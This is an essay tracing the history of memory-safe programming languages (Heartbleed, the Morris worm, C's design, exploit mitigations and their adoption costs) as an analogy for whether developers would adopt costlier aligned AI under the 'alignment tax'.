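# The slow move to memory-safe programming languages, and what it suggests about adopting safer but costlier AI

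## Memory safety and the question it raises for AI

A program is memory-safe if it can read and write only memory that it has obtained and that is still valid. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Go, Swift, Python and Rust, guarantee this for ordinary code. C and C++ do not, yet most operating systems, browsers and network software are written in them. A bug that breaks memory safety, called a memory-safety flaw, may let an attacker read secrets or take over the program. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper for the Atlantic Council, reports that Google and Microsoft each traced about 70 percent of the bugs they found to such flaws.

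Languages that rule these flaws out have existed since the 1960s, but they had drawbacks. For decades programmers went on writing the most exposed software in C and C++, and the move away from them is still unfinished in 2026. People who work on AI safety wonder whether their own field will be as slow to adopt safer technology. An aligned AI system, meaning one that reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, may well cost more than an unaligned one.

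### How a program uses memory

A computer's memory is, in effect, a long row of numbered bytes. A running program keeps its data there as objects, such as a list, a password or a message that has just come in over the network. The program has to reserve, or "allocate", enough bytes for each object and later release, or "free", them for other data. In Python and Java this happens automatically. In C and C++ the programmer writes the commands that allocate, resize and free each piece of memory, and can also refer to any location directly, whatever it contains. Herr and colleagues point out that this control is useful as well as dangerous, because C, which dates from 1972, gives the builders of operating systems the speed and direct access to the machine that they want. But a typo or a forgotten line can make the program access the wrong bytes.

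Memory errors can be spatial or temporal. *What is memory safety and why does it matter?*, an explainer based on a blog post by Alex Gaynor, illustrates both with an application that keeps to-do lists for many users. Suppose a list has ten items and the program fetches the eleventh. The bytes where that item would be may be the first item of another user's list. This is a spatial error, because the program has accessed memory outside the list. It could show one user another's data or, if it writes there, change that data. An attacker who controls what the program writes can do much worse. The Slammer worm of 2003 and the later WannaCry worm both exploited out-of-bounds writes.

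Now suppose a user deletes the list and the program then fetches its first item. The location was correct before the deletion, but the program has since released those bytes and may have stored another user's list there. This is a temporal error, usually called "use after free".

In both cases the stray bytes may well belong to the same program, so the operating system, which keeps separate programs apart, doesn't detect the error. Memory safety therefore has to hold for each object within a program.

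### Heartbleed

A flaw made public in April 2014 shows how small a mistake can break memory safety. Web servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, and many use a free library, OpenSSL, to do it. *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, 2012), an internet standard published in February 2012, added a "heartbeat" to TLS. One computer sends a short message and the other sends the same content back, which confirms that the connection is still alive.

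A heartbeat message has one byte for its type, two bytes for the length of its content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. A valid message with the content "hello" takes up at least 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes, and its length field holds 5. The server reads the 5, copies five bytes into its reply, and sends the reply.

The two-byte length field can hold any number up to 65,535. An attacker could send the same 24-byte message but with 65,535 in that field. OpenSSL never checked the number against the size of the message it had received, so the server copied 65,535 bytes (about 64 kilobytes) into its reply, starting at the "h" of "hello". The first five bytes were the content, the next 16 were the padding, and the other 65,514 were whatever lay beyond the message in the server's memory. The server sent them all to the attacker.

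OpenSSL (2014), in its advisory of 7 April, attributed Heartbleed to a "missing bounds check". An attacker could repeat the request as often as necessary, each time obtaining another chunk of memory of up to 64 kilobytes, according to the US government's alert, CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*. These chunks could contain passwords and the server's private encryption keys, so installing the corrected version was not enough. Virus Bulletin's *OpenSSL vulnerability lets attackers quietly steal servers' private keys* (2014) passed on a security firm's advice that owners of vulnerable servers should also generate new keys and replace their certificates.

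By then the flaw had been in released versions for two years, since OpenSSL 1.0.1 came out in March 2012. As *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) explained, many sites had recently moved to the affected versions because security professionals were urging developers to adopt newer forms of TLS, so people who had followed good advice were exposed.

The repair was a few lines long. *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), dated two days before the advisory, made the server compare the length a message should have with the length of the record received. The server discards the message if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 is greater than the record's length, where "payload" is the number in the length field. For the legitimate message, the sum is 24 and the record is 24 bytes long, so the server replies. For the attacker's message, the sum is 65,554 but the record is still 24 bytes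 long, so the server drops it without replying. A comment in the code refers to section 4 of the heartbeat standard, which had required this check from the start, but a programmer had to remember to write it and nobody had.

A memory-safe language keeps track of how long each object is, so programmers do not have to remember to check. An attempt to copy 65,535 bytes out of a 24-byte message causes an error. The server might crash, which can itself be a security problem, but it would not leak its keys. However, if a programmer keeps many users' messages in one large array, a read that runs from one message into the next is still inside the array and causes no error.

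### How languages prevent these errors

Language designers use three main methods to prevent memory errors. Bounds checks deal with spatial errors by comparing each position the program is about to use with the length of the object, and stopping the program if the position lies outside it. Garbage collection deals with temporal errors. Part of the running program frees objects that nothing else refers to any more, so the programmer never has to free memory and cannot do it too early. Ownership rules, which Rust made popular, also prevent temporal errors, but they are checked before the program runs. The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into machine instructions, rejects code that might use an object after it has been freed.

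Most safe languages combine them. Java has bounds checks and a garbage collector, while Rust has bounds checks and ownership.

### Running cost and switching cost

These protections have two drawbacks that are easy to confuse. The first is that a protected program uses extra time or memory each time it runs. A bounds check adds a comparison, and a garbage collector uses processor time and needs memory to work in. This overhead is trivial in a program that spends most of its time waiting for somebody to type, but it adds up in the core of an operating system, where the same few lines may run millions of times a second.

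The switching cost is the one-time cost of moving to a memory-safe language. The explainer *What is memory safety and why does it matter?* urges organisations to move, but acknowledges that those giving up C have to hire for different skills, retrain existing staff and rewrite large amounts of code. Herr and colleagues call the upfront costs massive, and include the difficulty of integrating rewritten parts with applications in other languages. Most of the expense comes from legacy code, meaning code in a memory-unsafe language that is still in use. A new project has no legacy code, so the explainer recommends starting there, although such a project may still need new testing and deployment tools.

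Heartbleed shows the difference between the computing time that safety checks take and the work of switching to a memory-safe language. The missing check would have added one addition and one comparison per heartbeat, which no user could have noticed. To get such checks automatically throughout OpenSSL, its developers would have had to rewrite the library in another language and then make the new version work with all the C programs that relied on the old one.

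Running cost grows with use, and whoever pays for the computers bears it for as long as the program is in use. Switching cost grows with the amount of legacy code and falls mainly on the software's makers, who are often not the people whose passwords leak. A technology can be cheap to run but very expensive to switch to, or the reverse, so "too expensive" is a poor explanation for slow adoption unless it is clear which cost is meant.

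### The alignment tax

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money or time an aligned AI system requires, or the capability it loses, compared with the best unaligned alternative. The concern predates the term's current use. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky whose title states that aligning an artificial general intelligence "adds significant development time". The usual reference for the concept is a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave at the conference EA Global in 2019. Christiano (2019), in *AI alignment landscape*, published the talk's main slide, a map of the work needed to make AI go well. In a comment there, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety".

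LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extreme cases. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If the tax is so high that alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Christiano's map covers the cases in between, where there are two ways to make progress. Companies and governments can become more willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by making alignable methods competitive. The history of memory safety has examples of both, since security agencies pressed software makers to accept the burden of safer languages and language designers worked to reduce that burden.

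Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay circulating by January 2023. A performance tax is the amount by which an aligned model scores lower on some task than the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a trained but unaligned model into one aligned well enough to release.

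Leike also proposed a way to put a number on the performance tax. If the aligned model needs T percent more computing power in use to get its score back up to Z, the tax is T percent. Suppose that it catches up only by producing two answers every time and keeping the better one. It then does twice the work, and the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers, but only on one task in ten, the average work per task is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original, which makes a tax of 30 percent. (The essay says 40; a reader's comment under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong post about it, caught the slip.)

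Measured like this, the performance tax is a running cost in the sense used above, because the operator pays it with every answer. The development tax looks more like a switching cost, though the fit is not perfect. Code moved to a safe language does not have to be moved again, whereas Leike expected today's alignment methods to stop working on more capable models, so developers would have to pay part of the development tax again.

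Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined the developer's side of the question in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). The paper assesses whether each proposal would produce an aligned system and whether it is competitive, and it divides competitiveness into two kinds. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry it out without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished product would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

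One of the eleven proposals is to train an AI agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, and then inspect it for deception. If the environment is very hard to simulate, training the agent may cost far more than a rival spends training a language model on text, in which case the proposal fails on training competitiveness. If the environment does not also teach the skills that customers pay for, the proposal fails on performance competitiveness. Hubinger wanted proposals that pass on both alignment and competitiveness, because doing nothing is also safe but helps nobody. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division but treats timing separately, since a method can be cheap and perform well but still be ready too late.

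Leike thought a developer in a competitive market would accept very little tax. Customers who reach a model over the internet can easily switch to another company, so a performance tax of even 10 percent might be prohibitive. A developer without competitors has less reason to avoid the tax, but still has some, because a less able model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales.

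The extra cost of safer AI matters less when a system doesn't have to compete in a market. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. If the computing for that research would cost 1 percent of what the next model costs to develop, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise it to only 11 percent, while the same tax would make a commercial product uncompetitive.

Some researchers doubt that the alignment tax will be large. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that a significant one looks increasingly unlikely, and Leike had already noted that alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores. If the tax is small for the systems that matter most, adoption should happen without outside pressure. But it may not be small for methods that offer firmer guarantees. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy,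 Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) observe that some safety approaches could provide more robust theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are more ad hoc and available sooner. They find it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030. They also want wider agreement on standards, because competitive pressure could lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

If a safer kind of AI worked but cost more to build or run than the alternative, would developers adopt it, and how soon?

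## 1960 to 2005: applications move to safe languages, operating systems do not

In 1961 Tony Hoare, a programmer at the British computer maker Elliott Brothers, began work on a compiler for the language Algol 60. His first design principle was "security". The compiler had to reject every program that broke the rules of the language, and every program it accepted had to give either a result or an error message that its programmer could understand. Compiled programs also checked that every subscript, the number that picks out an item in an array, was within the array's bounds. Customers received the first version in mid-1963.

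These were bounds checks, and they slowed programs down on a machine that was already slow. Years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off in finished programs. Hoare (1980) recalled in *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, his Turing Award lecture, that they unanimously said no, because they knew how often subscript errors happened in real use and that missing one could be disastrous. He was horrified that language designers and users had still not learned this lesson by 1980. He thought that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such a precaution would long have been illegal.

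But Elliott planned to write the filing system and other system software for its new machine, the Elliott 503, in assembly language, which is one step above raw machine instructions and has no such checks. Even in assembly language, the software filled the main memory and left no room for customers' programs. The hardware could not take more memory, and Elliott abandoned the project after more than thirty man-years of work.

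### Why C won

C came out of the same kind of shortage. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs started the operating system Unix on a machine with about 18 kilobytes of memory. The next machine had 24, and Unix took up half of that. The group considered using a major language of the day, such as Fortran or Algol 68, but the job seemed "hopelessly large" for their resources (Ritchie 1993, *The Development of the C Language*). Thompson wrote a tiny language called B instead, and Dennis Ritchie turned it into C between 1971 and 1973.

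C's handling of arrays made it small and fast, but also unsafe. When a C program uses an array, it generally gets only the address of the first item, with no record of the array's length. To find another item, the machine multiplies the subscript by the size of an item and adds the result to that address. Suppose ten two-byte numbers start at byte 1000. Counting from zero, item 3 is at byte 1006. Item 50 would be at byte 1100, and the machine will fetch whatever is there, even though the array ends at byte 1019. To check bounds, the program would have to store a length with each address.

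Text strings lost their stored lengths in a similar way. BCPL, an ancestor of C, stored the number of characters at the start of each string. Thompson replaced the count with a special character at the end, partly because a one-byte count limited a string's length and partly because keeping the count seemed less convenient. Ritchie recalled that type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another, "did not seem as important then", fifteen years before the first internet worm.

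For people who built operating systems, the real alternative to C was assembly language. Unix's developers had ruled out writing the system in B because B programs ran much more slowly than assembly. C was far more convenient than assembly, with little loss of speed or increase in program size, and in the summer of 1973 they rewrote the Unix kernel, the core of the operating system, in C.

After that, C and Unix helped each other spread. Programmers could move an operating system written in C to any computer with a C compiler, and Steve Johnson of Bell Labs wrote a compiler that was easy to adapt to new machines. During the 1980s, C compilers appeared for nearly every kind of computer, including personal computers, and one, GCC, was free. A standard library gave programmers ready-made routines that worked everywhere. Ritchie thought the success of Unix was the most important reason for C's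 success, but he also credited the language's simplicity and its closeness to real machines.

By then C was hard to fix. The committee that standardised it between 1983 and 1989 wanted compilers to check that programs passed the right kinds of data to functions. It added a new notation for this but still allowed the old one, because too much code used it. The US Defense Department instead sponsored a safer language, Ada, and later required its use in military software. Hoare, who had advised on the design, thought Ada was too complicated to be reliable.

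### Java, C# and the web

Business software changed much faster. Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995. Four years later, a survey found that 44 percent of North American developers were using it at least some of the time (Internet News, *Java's Use Continues Steady Growth*, 1999). Datamation reported from the same survey that they used it most for internet software, followed by large corporate applications.

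Microsoft followed with C#, a similar language, and a platform for it called .NET. The share of North American developers using Java as a principal language then fell from 51.4 percent in 2002 to 47.9 percent in 2005, according to a BusinessWeek article quoted in an online forum post, *java its so nineties* (Bailo, 2005). But the gains went to .NET and to LAMP, a set of free web software usually programmed in PHP, Perl or Python, and these are memory-safe too. The research firm Gartner estimated that C#, PHP, Java and similar languages accounted for 60 percent of new applications in 2006, and expected more than 80 percent by 2008. IT Jungle (2006) reported the estimate and remarked that such languages used computers less efficiently just when data centres were struggling with heat.

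In about a decade, most new applications came to be written in memory-safe languages. This is only a limited precedent for leaving C, because many of those who adopted these languages had never depended on it. Morgan (2006), in *Evans Data Poll Says J2EE Hits Tipping Point in the SMB Space*, described smaller companies that were adopting Java and had experience mostly in the older business languages COBOL and RPG, with a "smattering" of C or C++. In another survey, covered in eWeek's *Survey*, 52 percent of developers used Visual Basic, and Java and C# were popular among them. Visual Basic already checked array bounds and managed memory automatically. Much web software was also new, so it had no legacy code to convert.

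The new languages seemed to save programmers time, which gave them a selfish reason to switch. In *Comparing Observed Bug and Productivity Rates for Java and C++*, Phipps (1999) recorded his time and errors on two commercial projects, the first in C++ and the second in Java. The C++ code had about 18 bugs per thousand lines and the Java code 6, and each C++ bug took about 30 minutes to fix in testing, against 15 for Java, so C++ needed about six times as much debugging per line. Phipps also wrote between 30 and 200 percent more lines per minute in Java. He suspected that bugs took less time to fix in Java mainly because of its safe memory model, since memory mistakes cause the hardest bugs in C++, but he did not count those mistakes separately. The study also covered only his own work, and he used different tools for the second project.

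A larger comparison suggests that memory safety was only part of the attraction of safe languages. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (Prechelt, 2000) examined 80 programs that all turned telephone numbers into words. The median writing time was 3.1 hours for programs in scripting languages such as Python and Perl, and 10.0 hours for those in C, C++ and Java. Java was in the slower group even though it is as memory-safe as Python. The script writers were volunteers who reported their own hours, so the true gap may be smaller. Memory safety also doesn't guarantee correct programs. Half of the Java programs crashed when they met a telephone number with no digits, usually because of an illegal subscript.

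The Java programs also used about four times as much memory as the C and C++ programs, or more. A company that ran its own business software could buy a bigger server and weigh the expense against its programmers' salaries.

### The price of garbage collection

The effect of garbage collection on performance is hard to measure because Java programs contain no commands to free memory, so there is no manual version to compare them with. Hertz and Berger (2005), in *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management*, ran eight Java programs and recorded when each object was no longer needed. They then ran the programs again on a simulated computer that freed each object at the recorded point, much as a careful C programmer would have done. Both runs included Java's bounds checks, so the comparison isolates the effect of automatic freeing.

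The best of the five collectors they tested gave these averages:

| Memory used, relative to manual freeing | Running time, relative to manual freeing |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 69% longer |
| 2.5 times | 30% longer |
| 2.9 times | 17% longer |
| 3.5 times | 10% longer |
| 5.1 times | the same |

The first row shows the least memory the collector could run with. More memory helps because a collector runs whenever memory fills up, and each time it has to trace the objects still in use. If a program creates 200 megabytes of objects in total, a simple collector with 10 megabytes to spare runs about 20 times. With 40 megabytes to spare, it runs about 5 times and does roughly a quarter of the work.

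The collector slows programs much more when the computer itself runs short of memory. The operating system then moves some data to disk, and the collector keeps fetching it back to inspect it. With 63 megabytes available, one program took 25 seconds with manual freeing and 255 seconds with the collector. Another, with 36 megabytes, took 14 seconds with manual freeing and 211 with the collector.

Hertz and Berger concluded that garbage collection was a reasonable choice on a machine with more than three times the memory a program needed. They warned that performance would suffer substantially where a program had to compete with others for memory. A kernel always competes for memory, since applications cannot use any that it takes. A browser shares a home computer's memory with whatever else is open, and its maker can't add more. The maker of a small device can add memory, but has to pay for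 it in every unit sold.

Pauses were a further problem, because all the collectors in the study stopped the program while they worked. A brief pause does little harm in a payroll program, but a pause in the kernel holds up everything else on the computer. Other collectors, which Hertz and Berger did not test, had shorter pauses but made programs somewhat slower overall.

Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, had a more basic objection, that garbage collectors make poor use of the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. He made this argument in an August 2002 post to the GCC mailing list, *Re: Faster compilation speed*, after blaming garbage collection for that compiler's slowness. If a program frees an object immediately, the next object can reuse its memory while those bytes are still in the cache. A garbage collector leaves dead objects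 in memory for longer, so new ones go into memory that the processor has to fetch slowly. Torvalds also disliked the "mindset" of programmers who relied on collectors, and thought they created too many small objects.

Torvalds was open to an alternative to managing memory entirely by hand, in which a program counts the references to each object and frees it as soon as the count reaches zero. He thought a language that helped programmers keep these counts correctly could be pleasant to use and lose no speed, but that was "not the world we live in". Dewar (2002), who worked on GCC's Ada compiler, replied in the same discussion that garbage collection had rid GCC of a kind of bug that often corrupted memory. In his experience, wrong output had been a much more serious problem than time or space. They were discussing a compiler, which is an ordinary application, and the case for a garbage collector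 in a kernel was even weaker.

### How programmers choose a language

Runtime overhead does not fully explain why programs stayed in C and C++, because many of them could have run acceptably with a garbage collector. In *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013) studied how programmers choose languages. They analysed more than 200,000 open-source projects on the website SourceForge, checked some results against 590,000 projects on another site, and used surveys that ranged in size from about 1,000 to 13,000 people.

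One survey asked 1,679 people, 92 percent of them professional programmers, how strongly each of 14 factors had influenced the choice of language for their latest project. Open-source libraries came first, with more than 60 percent rating their influence medium or strong. The next four were the need to extend existing code, the group's earlier use of the language, the respondent's own familiarity with it, and the team's familiarity. Performance came sixth. Safety and correctness together came tenth, and simplicity came last, at about 25 percent.

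The pattern was stronger in large organisations, where existing code and group experience mattered more than in small ones. Correctness also mattered more in large organisations, but still less than existing code and group experience. In SourceForge data from 2000 to 2010, a simple model based only on a language's popularity and the developer's previous language predicted more than three quarters of language choices. Averaged across types of project, Java had a share of about 20 percent, C++ 17 percent, C 14 percent and C# 6 percent.

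In the same survey, 21 percent of respondents had learned the main language of their latest project while working on it, and people in their thirties were about as likely to have done so as people in their late twenties. So retraining was probably a smaller obstacle to switching languages than replacing code and libraries. A team adding a feature to a large C program will normally write it in C, even if everyone on the team knows Java.

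The respondents chose to take part, many after following links from technology news sites, and probably few of them worked on kernels. The survey also asked about safety and correctness in general, so it can't show how much weight people would give to memory safety if they understood the risk. Still, its results fit the history of Java, which spread fastest where there was little C to replace and soon had large libraries of its own.

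Meyerovich and Rabkin's earlier paper, *Socio-PLT*, suggested another reason why programmers give safety so little weight, which is that they cannot directly or immediately observe the benefits of many language features and so may not find them compelling. Elliott's customers had seen subscript errors in their own work and wanted to keep the checks. But a C programmer whose code reads a few bytes too many may never notice, because the program often keeps running normally.

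## 1988 to 2014: blocking attacks instead of removing the flaws

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program now known as the Morris worm began to spread across the internet, making the damage that an unchecked array could do hard to overlook. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, and the worm had affected between 3,000 and 6,000 of them at its height, according to estimates cited in Eugene Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

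One of the worm's ways in was a buffer overflow, a write past the end of the memory reserved for input, which Spafford (1989) described in *The Internet Worm*. Many machines ran a small server that answered requests for information about their users. It read each request with gets, a C library routine that copies a line of input into memory without checking that it fits. The worm sent 536 bytes, more than the server had room for. The excess overwrote part of the stack, where a running program keeps data such as the return address, the location of the instruction to run when the current function finishes. The new return address pointed into the worm's own input, which contained a few machine instructions. When the function finished, the computer ran them, and the worm could then issue commands to the machine.

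The worm also exploited a debugging option in mail software and guessed weak passwords, so a memory-safe language would have blocked only one of its ways in. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the worm had disrupted most of the country's major research centres. It did no permanent damage, but a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

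Spafford pointed out that experienced C programmers already knew that gets and similar routines were dangerous but kept using them, and that the forthcoming C standard would make them official. He expected new flaws to appear as memories of the worm faded. Fifteen years later he wrote that hundreds of buffer overflows had come to light since.

By then the internet was much larger and attacks were faster. Code Red in 2001, and Slammer and Blaster in 2003, all spread through buffer overflows in Microsoft software. *Cyclone* (Grossman, Hicks and colleagues, 2005) gave the example of the Witty worm, which appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was announced and infected all 12,000 vulnerable machines in 45 minutes. Few owners can install a correction within two days of an announcement.

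In a January 2002 memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose between the two. Microsoft already had its own memory-safe language, C#, but Windows stayed in C and C++. Like other operating system makers, the company relied heavily on mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit but don't remove it.

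### Four mitigations and how attackers got round them

In an attack like the worm's, the attacker has to overflow the buffer, change the return address, know which address to put there, and get the processor to run the code at that address. Each mitigation blocks one of these steps.

Stack canaries protect the return address. Each function puts a random number, the canary, between its own data and the return address, and checks it before returning. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary first, so the check fails and the program stops. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), a survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, reports an average slowdown of less than 1 percent. But a canary detects only writes that change it, and an attacker who controls an array index may be able to make the program write directly to the return address. Canaries also don't protect function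 pointers, which are other stored addresses that determine where a program goes next.

Non-executable memory blocks the last step. The operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, never both, so the processor will not run instructions that arrived as input. The hardware does the checking, so the slowdown is negligible. Attackers responded by using code that was already in the program. In return-oriented programming, they fill the stack with the addresses of short fragments of existing code, each ending in a "return" instruction. Each fragment performs a small operation and then returns to the next address. The standard C library usually contains enough fragments to carry out any computation.

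To write such a list, an attacker has to know where the fragments are, so address randomization loads a program's code and data at different locations each time. But memory-safety flaws can also leak addresses. Suppose an attacker learns that a library function is at byte 7,340,000, and finds from another copy of the library that a useful fragment lies 12,500 bytes after it. Randomization normally moves a library as one block, so the fragment must be at byte 7,352,500.

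Browsers made such leaks much easier to obtain, because a web page can run the attacker's JavaScript on the victim's computer. A common trick was to overwrite the stored length of a JavaScript string with a larger number and then read past the string's end. Szekeres and colleagues listed six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both randomization and non-executable memory, in software including Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash.

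Before a program jumps to a stored address, control-flow integrity checks that the address is one of the destinations the program's source code allows. The original version slowed programs by about 16 percent on average. The technique was not in general use by 2013, although later compilers and processors have adopted forms of it. Even a perfect version would leave some attacks possible, because an attacker may not need to redirect the program. If a variable records whether the user is an administrator, changing that variable is enough. Heartbleed only read memory, so none of these four mitigations would have stopped it.

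The first three appealed to software makers because they added almost no overhead when programs ran and took very little work to adopt. A company could protect millions of lines of legacy code by recompiling them with a new setting or updating the operating system.

### Three ways to make C itself safe

Researchers had meanwhile built tools that enforced memory safety in C programs. One of them, CCured, read an existing program and sorted its pointers, the variables that hold memory addresses, by how the program used them. A pointer that only referred to one object needed almost no checking. A pointer that moved through an array had to carry the array's bounds with it. A few pointers that the program used in more confusing ways needed records of the type of data they pointed to, which added a lot of overhead.

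Condit, Harren and colleagues (2003), in *CCured in the Real World*, found that the checks made standard test programs 7 to 56 percent slower. Among network programs, a file server showed no measurable slowdown because it spent most of its time waiting for data to arrive, while bind, which looks up the numeric addresses of websites, was 10 to 80 percent slower. The researchers also converted OpenSSL, the library where Heartbleed came to light eleven years later, and the safe version took 40 percent longer to run the library's tests. They ran a converted version of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, on their group's login server and noticed no difference in speed.

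Cyclone, a new dialect of C, required more from programmers but gave them more control. They chose the kind of each pointer themselves and could free memory safely in groups of objects instead of relying on a garbage collector. In *Cyclone*, Jim, Morrisett and colleagues (2002) converted twelve programs totaling 18,627 lines and had to change 1,452 lines, or 8 percent. Nearly a third of those changes replaced the one-character symbol for an ordinary pointer with the symbol for one that carries bounds. Web programs ran at almost full speed, but one program that did heavy mathematics took 2.85 times as long.

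The checks also exposed a bug in that program, which dated from the mid-1980s. Cyclone stopped it on an out-of-bounds access, and the researchers found that its polynomial multiplication routine was wrong. Four of the program's ten supplied test cases used the faulty code and had been giving unpredictable answers.

SoftBound required no changes to the source code. The compiler added bounds checks automatically and kept the bounds in a separate table, so the program's data stayed in its usual layout. Nagarakatte, Zhao and colleagues (2009) proved in *SoftBound* that this catches every spatial error, and measured an average slowdown of 67 percent. A companion tool, CETS, dealt with temporal errors. It gave each object a unique number, stored that number with every pointer to the object, and cancelled it when the program freed the object. With both tools, programs took 116 percent longer to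 run on average and 300 percent longer in the worst case.

SoftBound still had trouble with libraries that nobody had recompiled. If such a library changed a pointer, the table would keep the old bounds, and a false alarm could stop the program.

None of the three came into wide use. A 2005 talk, *Cyclone A Type Safe Dialect of C*, listed mostly university research projects as Cyclone's users. Szekeres and colleagues considered CCured and Cyclone impractical for large code bases because both needed source code annotations. They reported that most industry experts thought the same of any tool that needed them.

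The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how long it took to adapt a program for CCured. The mail server sendmail needed only about 200 changes in 105,000 lines, but someone who understood both sendmail and CCured had to find the right lines. Most of the programs that Cyclone's developers tested needed changes to 5 to 15 percent of the lines, whereas a move to Java meant rewriting almost everything. Even so, the developers conceded in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's that moving a program to Cyclone could be time-consuming.

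### Why mitigations fail when circumstances change

Mitigations added little overhead but gave incomplete protection, while more thorough tools added much more overhead. In *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (2026), Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert studied the gaps in protection by drawing a map of memory attacks. Each point on the map is something an attacker can do, such as read a stored address, and each line is an action that leads from one ability to the next. For each of 40 representative defences, they marked the lines it blocks and had a computer check whether an attacker could still reach a goal, such as stealing data or taking control, by another route.

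They call a defence fragile if it fails when an assumption behind it no longer holds. Control-flow integrity, for example, assumes that attackers cannot alter the program's code, because non-executable memory normally goes with read-only code. Graphics processors, the chips that do most machine-learning work, lack both protections. On the map, every defence against redirected jumps became fragile on these chips, because an attacker could overwrite the code directly. The defences that enforce memory safety were unaffected, because they stop the first illegal access, whatever the attacker planned to do next.

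Safe Rust and CCured were among the few defences that blocked every attack on the map on their own. SoftBound in its full form had no serious weakness against the spatial errors it was designed for, but a faster mode that checks only writes did. That mode cuts the average slowdown from 67 to 21 percent, and Nagarakatte and colleagues had reported that it still detected every security flaw in a set of tests. But an attacker can corrupt a program without an illegal write, contrary to the assumption behind this mode. A program that reads from the wrong place can pick up the wrong pointer and use it as if it were genuine. Jacobs and colleagues found several attacks of this kind that the faster mode misses, and it would also have missed Heartbleed.

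The map shows which attacks a design permits, but not how often anyone carries them out or how much work they take. A mitigation that forces attackers to find two flaws instead of one still has some value. Full memory safety can also fail when programs with different protections are combined. CCured lets a bad pointer exist and stops the program only when it tries to use it, whereas Rust relies on every pointer it receives already being good. If a CCured program passes a bad pointer to a Rust program, the pointer may get past both protections.

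### The 10 percent pattern

The usual explanation for the failure of the stronger defences is that they slowed programs down too much. As evidence, people most often cite Szekeres and colleagues, who wrote that techniques with an overhead of more than roughly 10 percent "do not tend to gain wide adoption in production environments". They added that some people put the limit for industry at an average of 5 percent, and cited the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a security competition, in support.

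Their comparison covers more than a dozen techniques, including these:

| Technique | Average slowdown | In wide use by 2013 | Main compatibility problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | Yes | Code generated while the program runs |
| Address randomization | 0% | Yes | Code must be movable |
| Stack canaries | 0% | Yes | None |
| Shadow stack | 5% | No | Error handling |
| Address randomization of the whole program, on 32-bit machines | 10% | No | Code must be movable |
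| Write Integrity Testing | 10% | No | Unprotected libraries; separately compiled parts |
| Control-flow integrity, original version | 16% | No | Unprotected libraries; separately compiled parts |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | No | None |
| SoftBound | 67% | No | Unprotected libraries |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | No | Unprotected libraries |

A shadow stack holds a second copy of the return addresses, which the program compares with the originals. Write Integrity Testing determines in advance which objects each instruction may write to. Baggy Bounds Checking rounds the size of every object up to a power of two, which makes the object's bounds quick to look up.

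The pattern is real, but these figures don't show that the limit is 10 percent. Every technique in use had an average slowdown of about zero, and the smallest slowdown among those not in use was 5 percent, so a limit of 1 percent or 4 percent would fit the data equally well. The figures are also rough, because they came from the developers of each technique, who used different machines and sometimes different test programs.

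The figures also don't show that slowness kept the other techniques from being adopted. Most of those techniques had trouble with unprotected libraries too, and none of the adopted ones did. A company that cannot recompile a library it bought from someone else may reject a tool for that reason alone. Szekeres and colleagues thought this had happened to Write Integrity Testing and control-flow integrity, whose performance overhead they considered low. They concluded that performance and "especially" compatibility were the main barriers.

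Comparing the two versions of address randomization comes closest to a fair test of whether slowdowns limited adoption. Most Linux distributions randomized the locations of libraries, which caused no noticeable slowdown, but left the main program at a fixed address. Randomizing that too would have slowed programs on 32-bit machines by 10 percent on average and by up to 26 percent. The method and the compatibility requirement were the same, so the slowdown is a likely reason for the difference. Baggy Bounds Checking also suggests that slowdowns mattered, since it worked with unprotected libraries but slowed programs by 60 percent and was not widely used. However, it missed use-after-free errors, so users would have had to accept that slowdown for only partial protection.

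Speed probably mattered, and even a 10 percent slowdown could be enough to prevent a technique from being adopted. But a safer technique with a smaller slowdown may still not be adopted if it doesn't work with existing code.

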